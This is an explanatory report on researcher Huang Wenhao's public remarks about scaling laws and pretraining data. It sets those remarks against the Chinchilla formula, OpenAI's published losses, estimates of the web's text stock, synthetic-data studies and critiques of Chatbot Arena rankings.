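# Huang Wenhao on scaling laws and pretraining data

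## Who Huang Wenhao is and what he has said in public

Huang Wenhao (黄文灏) is a Chinese computer scientist who led model training at the start-up 01.AI (零一万物) in 2023 and 2024, then worked for about two years in Seed, the ByteDance group that builds the company's large language models. Such models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. For years developers improved them mainly by increasing the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute, which is the total amount of calculation used in training. People who have run such training, as Huang has, know things that outsiders don't about whether this still works and whether enough text remains for it. But Huang has said little in public about either question, and nearly all of it comes from one press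 briefing in May 2024.

### Career

According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏已离职*, a news item on the Chinese site DoNews, Huang earned his doctorate at Peking University in 2015 with research on deep learning. He then joined Microsoft Research Asia, where he worked on chatbots that carry out tasks, and his research on language understanding went into products such as Office and Teams. He next worked on health and the life sciences at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 he became a co-founder of Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI. As vice-president for algorithms, he was in charge of pretraining and of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. He led the training of the company's Yi models, including Yi-34B, which has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

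He left 01.AI in August 2024 for ByteDance. There he managed technical projects and planning under Zhu Wenjia, then the head of the large-model team, according to an unnamed person close to the company in Pandaily's *Former 01.AI Core Member Joins ByteDance’s AI Team Amidst 01.AI’s Strategic Refocus*. In February 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind to lead Seed's basic research (TechNode, *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead*, 2025). ByteDance's internal system soon listed Wu as Huang's manager too, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. From then on Huang worked mainly on evaluating models rather than training them, with some research planning and recruiting.

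News of his departure comes from 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职* (2026), a column published on the Phoenix news portal on 19 October 2026. The columnist cited unnamed insiders, who believed he might start a company. DoNews relayed the column, so the two count as one source. A follow-up on 2 November, 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026), added that Seed was then spreading its evaluation work across several engineering teams. None of these accounts quotes Huang or ByteDance.

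In 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, published on 20 October 2026, a columnist guessed that evaluation no longer satisfied Huang's ambitions. The columnist also wrote that good public text is nearly exhausted and that scaling laws are facing a bottleneck. These last two opinions are the columnist's own, though a reader could mistake them for Huang's because the article is about his exit.

### The briefing of May 2024

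01.AI launched Yi-Large, a closed model with roughly 100 billion parameters, on 13 May 2024. Lee claimed that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, and CGTN's *AI expert Kai-Fu Lee's new large model surpasses GPT-4* (2024) reported that it ranked third in the world on the main English measure of AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to judge the answers. About a week later, Yi-Large came seventh overall on Chatbot Arena and tied for first with GPT-4o in Chinese. Chatbot Arena users type a question and pick the better answer without seeing the models' names. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, so a win over a stronger opponent earns more points than a win over a weaker one.

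Lee was so pleased that he held an online briefing for a small group of reporters, and Huang joined him as head of model training. The surviving partial transcript is a repost on Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language portal. The outlet that first published it is unknown, so the record of Huang's exact wording is second-hand.

Huang spoke eight times. He said 01.AI believed that bigger models and more compute would keep raising intelligence. Asked about a data shortage, he said the company had not run into one. When a reporter asked how 01.AI had caught up so fast, he partly credited its long early work on data quality. Answering the same question, he also disagreed with his chief executive, who had just said that 01.AI started seven to ten years behind OpenAI and Google. Huang thought the gap had never been that wide.

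Half of his answers were about evaluation, well before ByteDance made that his job. He pointed out that the older benchmarks (sets of test questions for comparing models) have a fixed list of questions. His examples were MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer can raise a model's score on such a benchmark with synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model instead of collected from people, that targets its questions. Huang declined to call this cheating, since the model does get better at something, but a reader who compares two scores can't tell which abilities each developer has worked on. On Chatbot Arena the questions come from users and keep changing, so developers can't prepare for them in the same way, and human voters don't choose answers the way GPT-4 does.

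A reporter objected that ordinary users might ask less demanding questions than specialists. Huang pointed to the site's new category of hard prompts, where Yi-Large ranked higher than it did overall, and added that the company's internal tests had roughly matched the public vote.

Huang's argument about fixed questions is sound, and it matters for all his other claims, because a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that scaling works if the developer may have written training data with the benchmark in mind. His case for the Arena is weaker. Voters choose the answer they like, which may not be the most correct one, and he was praising a ranking on which his own model had just done well. Outsiders cannot check the internal tests.

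He was more cautious about multimodal models. When asked whether one model for text, sound, images and video was certain to be the way forward, he said this was an open question that experiments would have to settle. He wanted to know whether learning to understand and generate these media raises the upper limit of a model's intelligence, and said 01.AI's first results looked promising. He mentioned a small model that could already take in and generate any of them but had not yet been scaled up.

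01.AI held the briefing to publicise a ranking, which limits how much one can conclude from Huang's remarks. He gave no loss figures or token counts, and he told the reporters that he could not conveniently go into detail about the data work in progress. His experience at that point also came from a small laboratory. Lee put the staff for models and infrastructure at under 100 people, compared with about 1,000 at OpenAI, and 01.AI's compute at roughly 5 per cent of what Google or OpenAI had.

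A short search found no posts by him on Zhihu, the large Chinese question-and-answer site, and no other interviews, though either may exist. Papers that list him as a co-author don't necessarily show his views, because a co-author may not have written a given sentence or even agree with it. The name 黄文浩, which has a different last character, is also romanized as Huang Wenhao, so work under that spelling may be someone else's. That leaves no dated public statement from his two years at ByteDance to compare with the briefing, and no basis for saying whether he changed his mind.

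### Tokens, loss and the Chinchilla formula

A language model reads text as tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word, and developers count training data in tokens. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

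or, in words, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average. It can't fall to zero, because people's next words are never fully predictable.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

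$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, so it should equal the unpredictability of the text itself. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from a model's limited size, even after perfect training, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training it for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. In the published fit, $E$ is 1.69. The other constants, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reprints, are $A \approx 406.4$, $B \approx 410.7$, $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$.

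With these numbers, ten times more data shrinks the last term to about 52 per cent of its former size, and a model ten times larger shrinks the middle term to about 46 per cent. Each further factor of ten shrinks the term by the same proportion, so the absolute gain is smaller each time, and nothing reduces $E$. The formula therefore predicts continued but diminishing gains, which is why two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether scaling "still works".

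The formula also has no symbol for the quality of the text. A trillion tokens of spam and a trillion tokens of textbooks give the same $D$, and the difference appears only when someone refits the constants on the other text. $D$ also counts only fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on web pages and on computer code, found similar behaviour, and concluded that the choice of dataset did not matter as long as the model goes through the data no more than once.

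They built the formula to decide how to spend a given budget. Training takes roughly $C \approx 6ND$ operations, so for a fixed $C$ a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Substituting $D = C/6N$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one per cent more tokens, so the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 from this method. Two other methods, which estimated the optimum more directly from the training runs, gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.49 and 0.51. All three results contradicted Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who advised in 2020 that, with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the text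 only 1.8 times larger. On the newer estimate, model size and text should both grow about 3.2 times.

The team tested this by training a model called Chinchilla on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The constants above give these predictions:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
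|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but was trained on much more data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU. Developers had kept training data at around 300 billion tokens while models grew, but after Chinchilla they had to plan for data as a limit.

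The constants have held up less well than the advice. For Gopher's budget, the formula pointed to a model of 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion that the team chose. To explain the mismatch, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from the published plots and fitted the same formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding the constants for print had also added a substantial bias, which affects the second decimals in the table as well. The published error margins were implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 experiments and the team had probably run fewer than 500. The new fit agrees with the other two methods, which strengthens the case for growing model and data together.

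*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the training budget, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. The usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use will therefore often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule prescribes.

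Forecasting loss with the formula is harder than using it to choose a ratio. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions were poor, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Predicting the effect of a further tenfold increase in compute requires this kind of forecast.

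## Whether larger models and more compute still bring gains

At the May 2024 briefing, a reporter noted that some companies were turning to small models and asked whether competing on parameter counts still made sense. Huang replied that 01.AI would always want to build larger models because its mission was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. In the Wenxuecity transcript, he says in English that the company believes in the scaling law. He expected its models to become more intelligent step by step as they grew or as the company used more compute.

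A scaling law predicts loss, but Huang was talking about intelligence, so his claim also depends on the assumption that abilities improve as loss falls.

Huang believed in scale, but he attributed 01.AI's progress in catching up mostly to its methods. He credited its early work on data, and said the company had also made the right decision at every step of training, which he thought was harder than it looks. After the data work, the team ran scaling experiments, and only then released a first model. It kept improving the data as it scaled up, and the larger runs went smoothly because of the earlier groundwork. Huang also stressed that the company designed its algorithms together with its infrastructure, the machines and software that run the training, to get more out of its chips.

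### How small experiments predict a large run

A company can afford a very large training run only once, so it tests its choices on small runs first. The team fixes a recipe, including the model's design and the data mixture (the shares of web pages, code, books and so on). It trains a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fits a curve such as the Chinchilla formula to their final losses, and extends the curve to the size it wants to build. Doing this for two recipes shows which should reach a lower loss at full scale. That may not be the recipe that does better in the small runs, because the curves can cross. During the large run, engineers can compare the actual loss with the prediction, and a gap may be a sign of a software fault or bad data.

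To see what the formula promises, take a model with 34 billion parameters, the size of Yi-34B, and 3.1 trillion tokens of text. With DeepMind's published constants the loss is

$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.107 + 0.131 \approx 1.93$$

where the second term comes from the model's limited size and the third from the limited text. Now make both ten times larger. Training compute rises a hundredfold, from about $6 \times 10^{23}$ to $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and

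$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.049 + 0.069 \approx 1.81$$

Putting the whole hundredfold increase into the model would give a loss of about 1.84, and putting it all into text would give about 1.83, so growing both is better. A second hundredfold increase would lower the loss only to about 1.75. DeepMind fitted these constants to its own text and models, so the example shows the shape of the curve but is not a forecast for Yi.

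A hundred times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.12. The geometric mean probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14.6 to 16.4 per cent. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens test nothing very interesting, so a small fall can include a large improvement on a few important tokens. Suppose that a model learns a kind of reasoning that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1. The average falls by 0.004. A fall of 0.12 could include many such changes or none, and the formula has no term to distinguish the two cases.

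### 01.AI gives up its largest model

Within weeks of Huang's answer, 01.AI had stopped building larger models. In Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), which carries an interview by the Chinese outlet LatePost, Lee dates the decision to between May and June 2024. The company then dropped Yi-X-Large, the planned successor to Yi-Large, and turned to models faster and cheaper to run. By January 2025 most of its training and infrastructure staff were moving to a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

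Lee told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in the scaling law to doubting it. He said returns were clearly diminishing by September and October 2024. As a rough illustration, he said that going from one chip to ten might yield the value of 9.5, but going from 100,000 to a million might yield the value of only 300,000. He said only large companies could afford such models. A start-up renting 5,000 or 10,000 chips would spend 200 to 300 million dollars a year, possibly many times its revenue.

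He gave a different account in an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr on 7 January 2025. In the English version, KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he denied that the decision came from doubt about scaling laws and described it as a practical one about resources. He also praised Alibaba for going ahead with very large models.

The two interviews give motives that are hard to reconcile, but their economics are consistent. A company can accept the formula, including its diminishing returns, and still find the next step too expensive. By Lee's figures, buying ten times as many chips triples the useful result, and a large company might pay for that even if a start-up would not. None of this shows what Huang thought. He had left in August 2024, and there is no record of whether he supported dropping Yi-X-Large.

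### The looped models of 2025

The source for 2025 is a co-written paper, not a statement by Huang. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Wenhao Huang of ByteDance Seed among its 33 authors. He is almost certainly the same man, since the name, employer and date all fit, though the author list doesn't give his name in Chinese characters, which would settle it. He is one of 30 core contributors and one of four corresponding authors. The second role suggests he had a larger part in the project.

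The paper introduces a family of small models called Ouro. An ordinary language model passes its internal representation of the text through a stack of layers once, and then predicts the next token. Ouro passes it through the same stack several times:

$$F^{(t)} = \text{output} \circ \underbrace{M \circ M \circ \cdots \circ M}_{t \text{ passes}} \circ \text{input}$$

$M$ is the whole stack of layers, and its parameters are the same on every pass. The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers. Four passes give it the depth of a 96-layer model without increasing the memory needed for parameters, but they take roughly four times as much compute per token as one pass. A learned "exit gate" can save some of that compute by stopping early on easy tokens.

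Huang had said in 2024 that intelligence would rise with larger models *or* with more compute. Looping adds compute while the model stays the same size, and performance did rise, up to a point. Zhu and colleagues trained both models with four passes in the later stages and then varied the number when testing them on MMLU, the broad exam:

| Passes through the layers | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU (%) | Ouro 2.6B, MMLU (%) |
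|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 |

The second pass helps a great deal, but the fourth hardly helps at all. Running more passes than the model was trained with makes the answers worse. The team began training with eight passes but cut the number to four because the loss spiked and the updates became erratic. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), an earlier paper on much smaller models, found similarly diminishing gains. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of effective depth, whether the depth came from new layers or from looping.

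The 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen3, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 82.4 per cent to Qwen3's 59.6 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but 67.4 to Qwen3's 73.2 on MMLU, which depends more on stored facts. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of looping, because the models were trained on different text. Ouro's last pretraining stage contained many worked questions and answers, and Huang's own warning about raising scores on fixed benchmarks applies here, even though the team removed overlaps with the test questions.

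The controlled experiments are more convincing. In one, Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, and found that models with and without loops stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter. In another, models had to solve nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the hardest set, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8 per cent right. A 3-layer model looped four times, which does the same amount of calculation, got 92.2 per cent, though a 6-layer model looped twice got only 35.1 per cent. Extra computation can therefore make a model better at combining the facts it has stored, but storing more facts still takes more parameters.

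The paper calls loop depth a third scaling axis beside model size and data, and its introduction mentions data scarcity as a reason to look for one. Huang may or may not have agreed with that argument, but he worked on a way to use more compute without a larger model.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Much better evidence on Huang's 2024 claim came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to adopt loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a shared measure for safety standards, and accepted that the figures would also help competitors.

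Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen text from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The values can't be compared with the 1.93 in the example above, because the text is different and code is easier to predict than prose.

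Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory. That is a fair reading for 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that reached a lower loss. Lee's complaint of January 2025 therefore fits OpenAI's situation at the time, when size still helped but pretraining as a whole had slowed. If he meant that the slowdown was permanent, he was wrong.

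The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, and the loss per token can rise without the model getting worse. That could have hidden some progress in the slow years, but it poorly explains a steep fall in 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's scaling-law work in 2020, published Anthropic's own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that this curve also falls over time.

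The step from loss to intelligence is harder to confirm. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures from Pachocki's post: GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Nobody had worked out in advance that a drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 would bring this ability. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but he cannot derive them from the number.

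Abilities can also improve while loss stays the same. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but two composite measures of ability, ECI and MCI, showed no matching change in trend. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes as a hypothesis.

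Models have become more intelligent, as Huang expected, but less steadily than his phrase "step by step" suggests, and a good part of the gain came from training that he left out of that sentence.

### More compute or better methods

OpenAI published its losses by date, not by compute, so they can't show what caused the fall. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once, in several runs of increasing size. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, the steep fall came partly from using up this backlog, and the pace may not last.

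Unlike a company's release history, an experiment can hold compute fixed and change everything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public model recipes and public training datasets, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training text varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. They expressed each improvement as a gain in compute efficiency, where a gain of 2 means that half the compute reaches the same score. At a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer model recipes a gain of 3.7.

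Better methods therefore bring large gains even when compute does not grow. It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to large models, because the budget was about 60,000 times smaller than that of the 34-billion-parameter example. Still, they are consistent with the order of work Huang described in 2024, when he put data before size. They also make OpenAI's falling loss weaker evidence for his belief in compute than it appears. Experiments that change only model size and the amount of text, such as DeepMind's, provide stronger evidence.

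ByteDance is now counting on both larger models and more compute. On 3 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, Huang's first manager there, gave an unusually open talk about Seed's plans, most of which 王 (2026) printed in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Zhu called sufficient scaling a necessary condition for reaching the upper limit of intelligence. He argued that small models may do well on everyday tasks but are much more limited on rare ones, because it takes a larger model to pick up valuable signals that are sparse in the training text. Seed's next base model will therefore have more parameters. ByteDance has also declined to invest in other companies that build general-purpose models, in order to concentrate its resources. 凤凰网's account of the talk adds a Bloomberg report from May that management was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027.

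If Zhu is right about rare tasks, a small fall in average loss might be worth spending a lot of money on. But he was defending an expensive strategy, and he conceded that Seed remained well behind the leading American laboratories. He said that with fewer resources, Seed could compete only by getting much more out of its compute. One of his examples was Hyper-Connections, which changes how information travels between layers and, he said, made one type of model learn 1.8 times as fast. Another was Ouro, which grew out of work that Seed began in 2024 to save memory by using each parameter several times. 凤凰网 mentions unconfirmed reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar design.

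Zhu said that Seed's pretraining loss had fallen fairly quickly during 2026, but he did not give the loss values or the compute used. Huang had already left by then, and whether he shares his former manager's confidence is unknown.

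## How much training data is left, and what synthetic data can add

Larger models need more text, so Huang's belief in scale would be of little use if text were running out. When a reporter at the May 2024 briefing asked whether AI training had hit a data famine, Huang replied that 01.AI had not encountered one, according to the Wenxuecity transcript. He said that, as far as the company could see, its data could still grow by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that recent multimodal findings might add another factor of ten to a hundred.

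He gave no starting point for these figures. The obvious one is the 3.1 trillion tokens on which 01.AI trained its first Yi models. Ten times that is 31 trillion tokens, and a hundred times is 310 trillion. Both figures would be higher if he started from Yi-Large, which may have used more. Huang also didn't say whether he meant raw web pages or text that had passed the company's filters, which languages he included, or whether a second pass through the same text counts as more data. Counting raw rather than filtered text can by itself change the answer by a factor of ten.

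### Estimates of the stock of text

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the research group Epoch AI that was later revised with figures for 2024. It uses Google's index of about 250 billion pages to represent the searchable web. With an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

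Much of this is spam, boilerplate or other poor text. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text without making a model much worse. The last column below applies that share to their median estimates.

| Stock of text | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | Usable after filtering (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
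| Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages | 130 | 13–52 |
| Searchable web | 510 | 51–204 |
| Whole web, including private platforms and messages | 3,100 | 310–1,240 |

Huang's lower figure of 31 trillion is well within the usable part of Common Crawl. His upper figure of 310 trillion is more than the searchable web would yield after filtering, even counting all languages, and the Yi models were built mainly for Chinese and English. The private text in the last row would help, but using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and no single company holds it all.

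Training on the same text more than once could make up some of the difference. A model learns less from each additional pass, and Villalobos and colleagues treat repetition as multiplying the filtered stock by three to five. That makes the searchable web equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens of new text. Huang's upper figure is therefore possible if he was counting repeated passes or raw text, but it is hard to defend as an estimate of good new text.

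Other developers have already used much of his first order of magnitude. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens by the time of the briefing, almost five times Yi's total. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion. Huang was right that a company in 01.AI's position could find a lot more text, since the top of the training-set range is about six and a half times Yi's total, but that is still only a fifteenth of 310 trillion.

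The multimodal claim is harder to assess. If Huang meant the two gains to multiply, the total would be between 310 and 31,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens, and all video to 1,350 trillion. Images and video could therefore cover the lower total, but the upper total is more than six times their estimates for text, images and video combined. Cutting video into finer pieces would produce more tokens, but a model would not learn proportionally more from them. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

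Researchers expected a shortage of training text because demand was growing much faster than supply. The largest training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the stock of web text by 0 to 10 per cent. If both trends continued, developers would use the whole effective stock in a single training run by about 2028, or a year earlier if they trained smaller models on extra text.

Prominent researchers have seemed to disagree much more than this. Tramel (2026), in a talk on synthetic data, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because "we have but one internet". Tramel pairs this with a November 2025 remark by Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models and saw "no walls in sight" after a large improvement between two versions. Both can be right, because Sutskever was talking about the supply of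 text and Vinyals about results, which also improve with better methods and better data.

### What more text alone would buy

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much Huang's extra data would help. For a model with 34 billion parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of about 1.93. Ten times as much text lowers the predicted loss to 1.87, and a hundred times as much lowers it to 1.83. The second step needs ten times as much new text as the first and lowers the loss about half as much. Even unlimited text would not bring the loss below 1.80, because the model's size then sets the limit.

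At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need 15.5 trillion parameters to make good use of 310 trillion tokens. Training it would take about $2.9 \times 10^{28}$ operations, some 46,000 times the compute of the 34-billion-parameter example. A company with 5 per cent of Google's compute would run out of compute long before it used all that text. 01.AI could therefore plausibly have met no shortage, but its experience is weak evidence about the largest laboratories, which have enough compute to train on much more data.

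### Synthetic data and the benchmarks

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which comes to roughly 46 trillion tokens a year, about fifteen times Yi's training set. Huang did not mention synthetic data when the reporter asked about a data shortage. In his only remark on it found for this report, he warned that developers can use it to target fixed benchmarks.

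He preferred Chatbot Arena, arguing that nobody can predict its users' questions, so nobody can tune a model for them and the ranking reflects overall ability.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of that argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in the Arena. This gives them a stake in the matter, but it also gave them access to questions the site had sent to Cohere's models. They examined about 197,000 single-question conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. On average, about a fifth of a month's questions were repeats or near-repeats of others, and 7.3 per cent of December's questions were asked again word for word in January.

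The mix of questions shifted over longer periods, as Huang said. Chinese questions made up 16.4 per cent of the total in March 2024, shortly before his briefing, and 6.2 per cent in January 2025. But a developer with one month's questions still has a fair idea of what the following month's will look like.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, training each one further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The copies differed only in the share of Arena conversations in that set. The team compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena users. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, the copy with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. Their MMLU scores were 66.5,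 64.4 and 65.9 respectively, so the Arena data improved the model's answers to Arena questions but not its general performance.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions and that a language model, not people, judges the answers. This is a fair point, and Huang found the same two faults in older tests. We can't tell from the experiment how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard. But it does show that training on users' past questions helps with other questions from the same users, and Huang's argument assumed that such training would not help.

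A developer can also enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Because each score is partly luck, the highest of several tends to be too high. When Singh's team entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that these scores were within the margin of error, and that even 50 private versions would add only about 11 points, a gain that disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena has the better case on this point, because the paper's larger figures come from a simulation and are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

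Llama 4 is a simpler counterexample. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta had not made clear that the version of the model it entered was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". Meta did not need to predict the questions, because voters' tastes in answers are much more stable than the subjects they ask about, and a developer can train a model to suit those tastes. The Decoder quotes the Arena's team as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That may be true for a product, but training a model to suit voters' tastes undermines Huang's claim that the ranking reflects overall ability.

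The Arena is harder to prepare for than MMLU, as Huang said, but he was wrong that nobody can prepare for it. He told the reporters that the Yi-Large model on the Arena was identical to the one in 01.AI's products. If so, the company had not entered a special version, whereas Meta later did.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

Raising a score on a known test is a narrow use of synthetic data. To relieve a data shortage, synthetic text would have to replace human text in pretraining, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that it can. A model's output tends to leave out rare words and unusual ideas, so a model trained on it learns from less varied text than the first model did. If developers repeat this over several generations, quality can fall badly, a problem researchers call model collapse.

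Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran the largest controlled comparison described here so far, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. They started with unfiltered English text from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in the style of an encyclopaedia or as questions and answers. In one sample, the model turned a shop listing for a Porsche part into a tidy article that added almost no information. For a third kind of data, the model wrote whole textbooks from outlines based on web pages, including an outline for a ten-chapter textbook on a baseball team's spring training.

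Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. But with a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. Textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind it. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 per cent.

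A speed-up of five to ten times is worth nearly one of Huang's orders of magnitude if it holds for large models and good data, but the gain there may be smaller. The comparison was with unfiltered web text, and rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so some of the gain would probably disappear in a comparison with a well-filtered dataset. The advantage of the one-third textbook mixture over web text also shrank as models grew, and a high share of synthetic text worked less well in larger models. These trends come from models far smaller than Yi-34B, and the curves beyond 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens are extrapolations.

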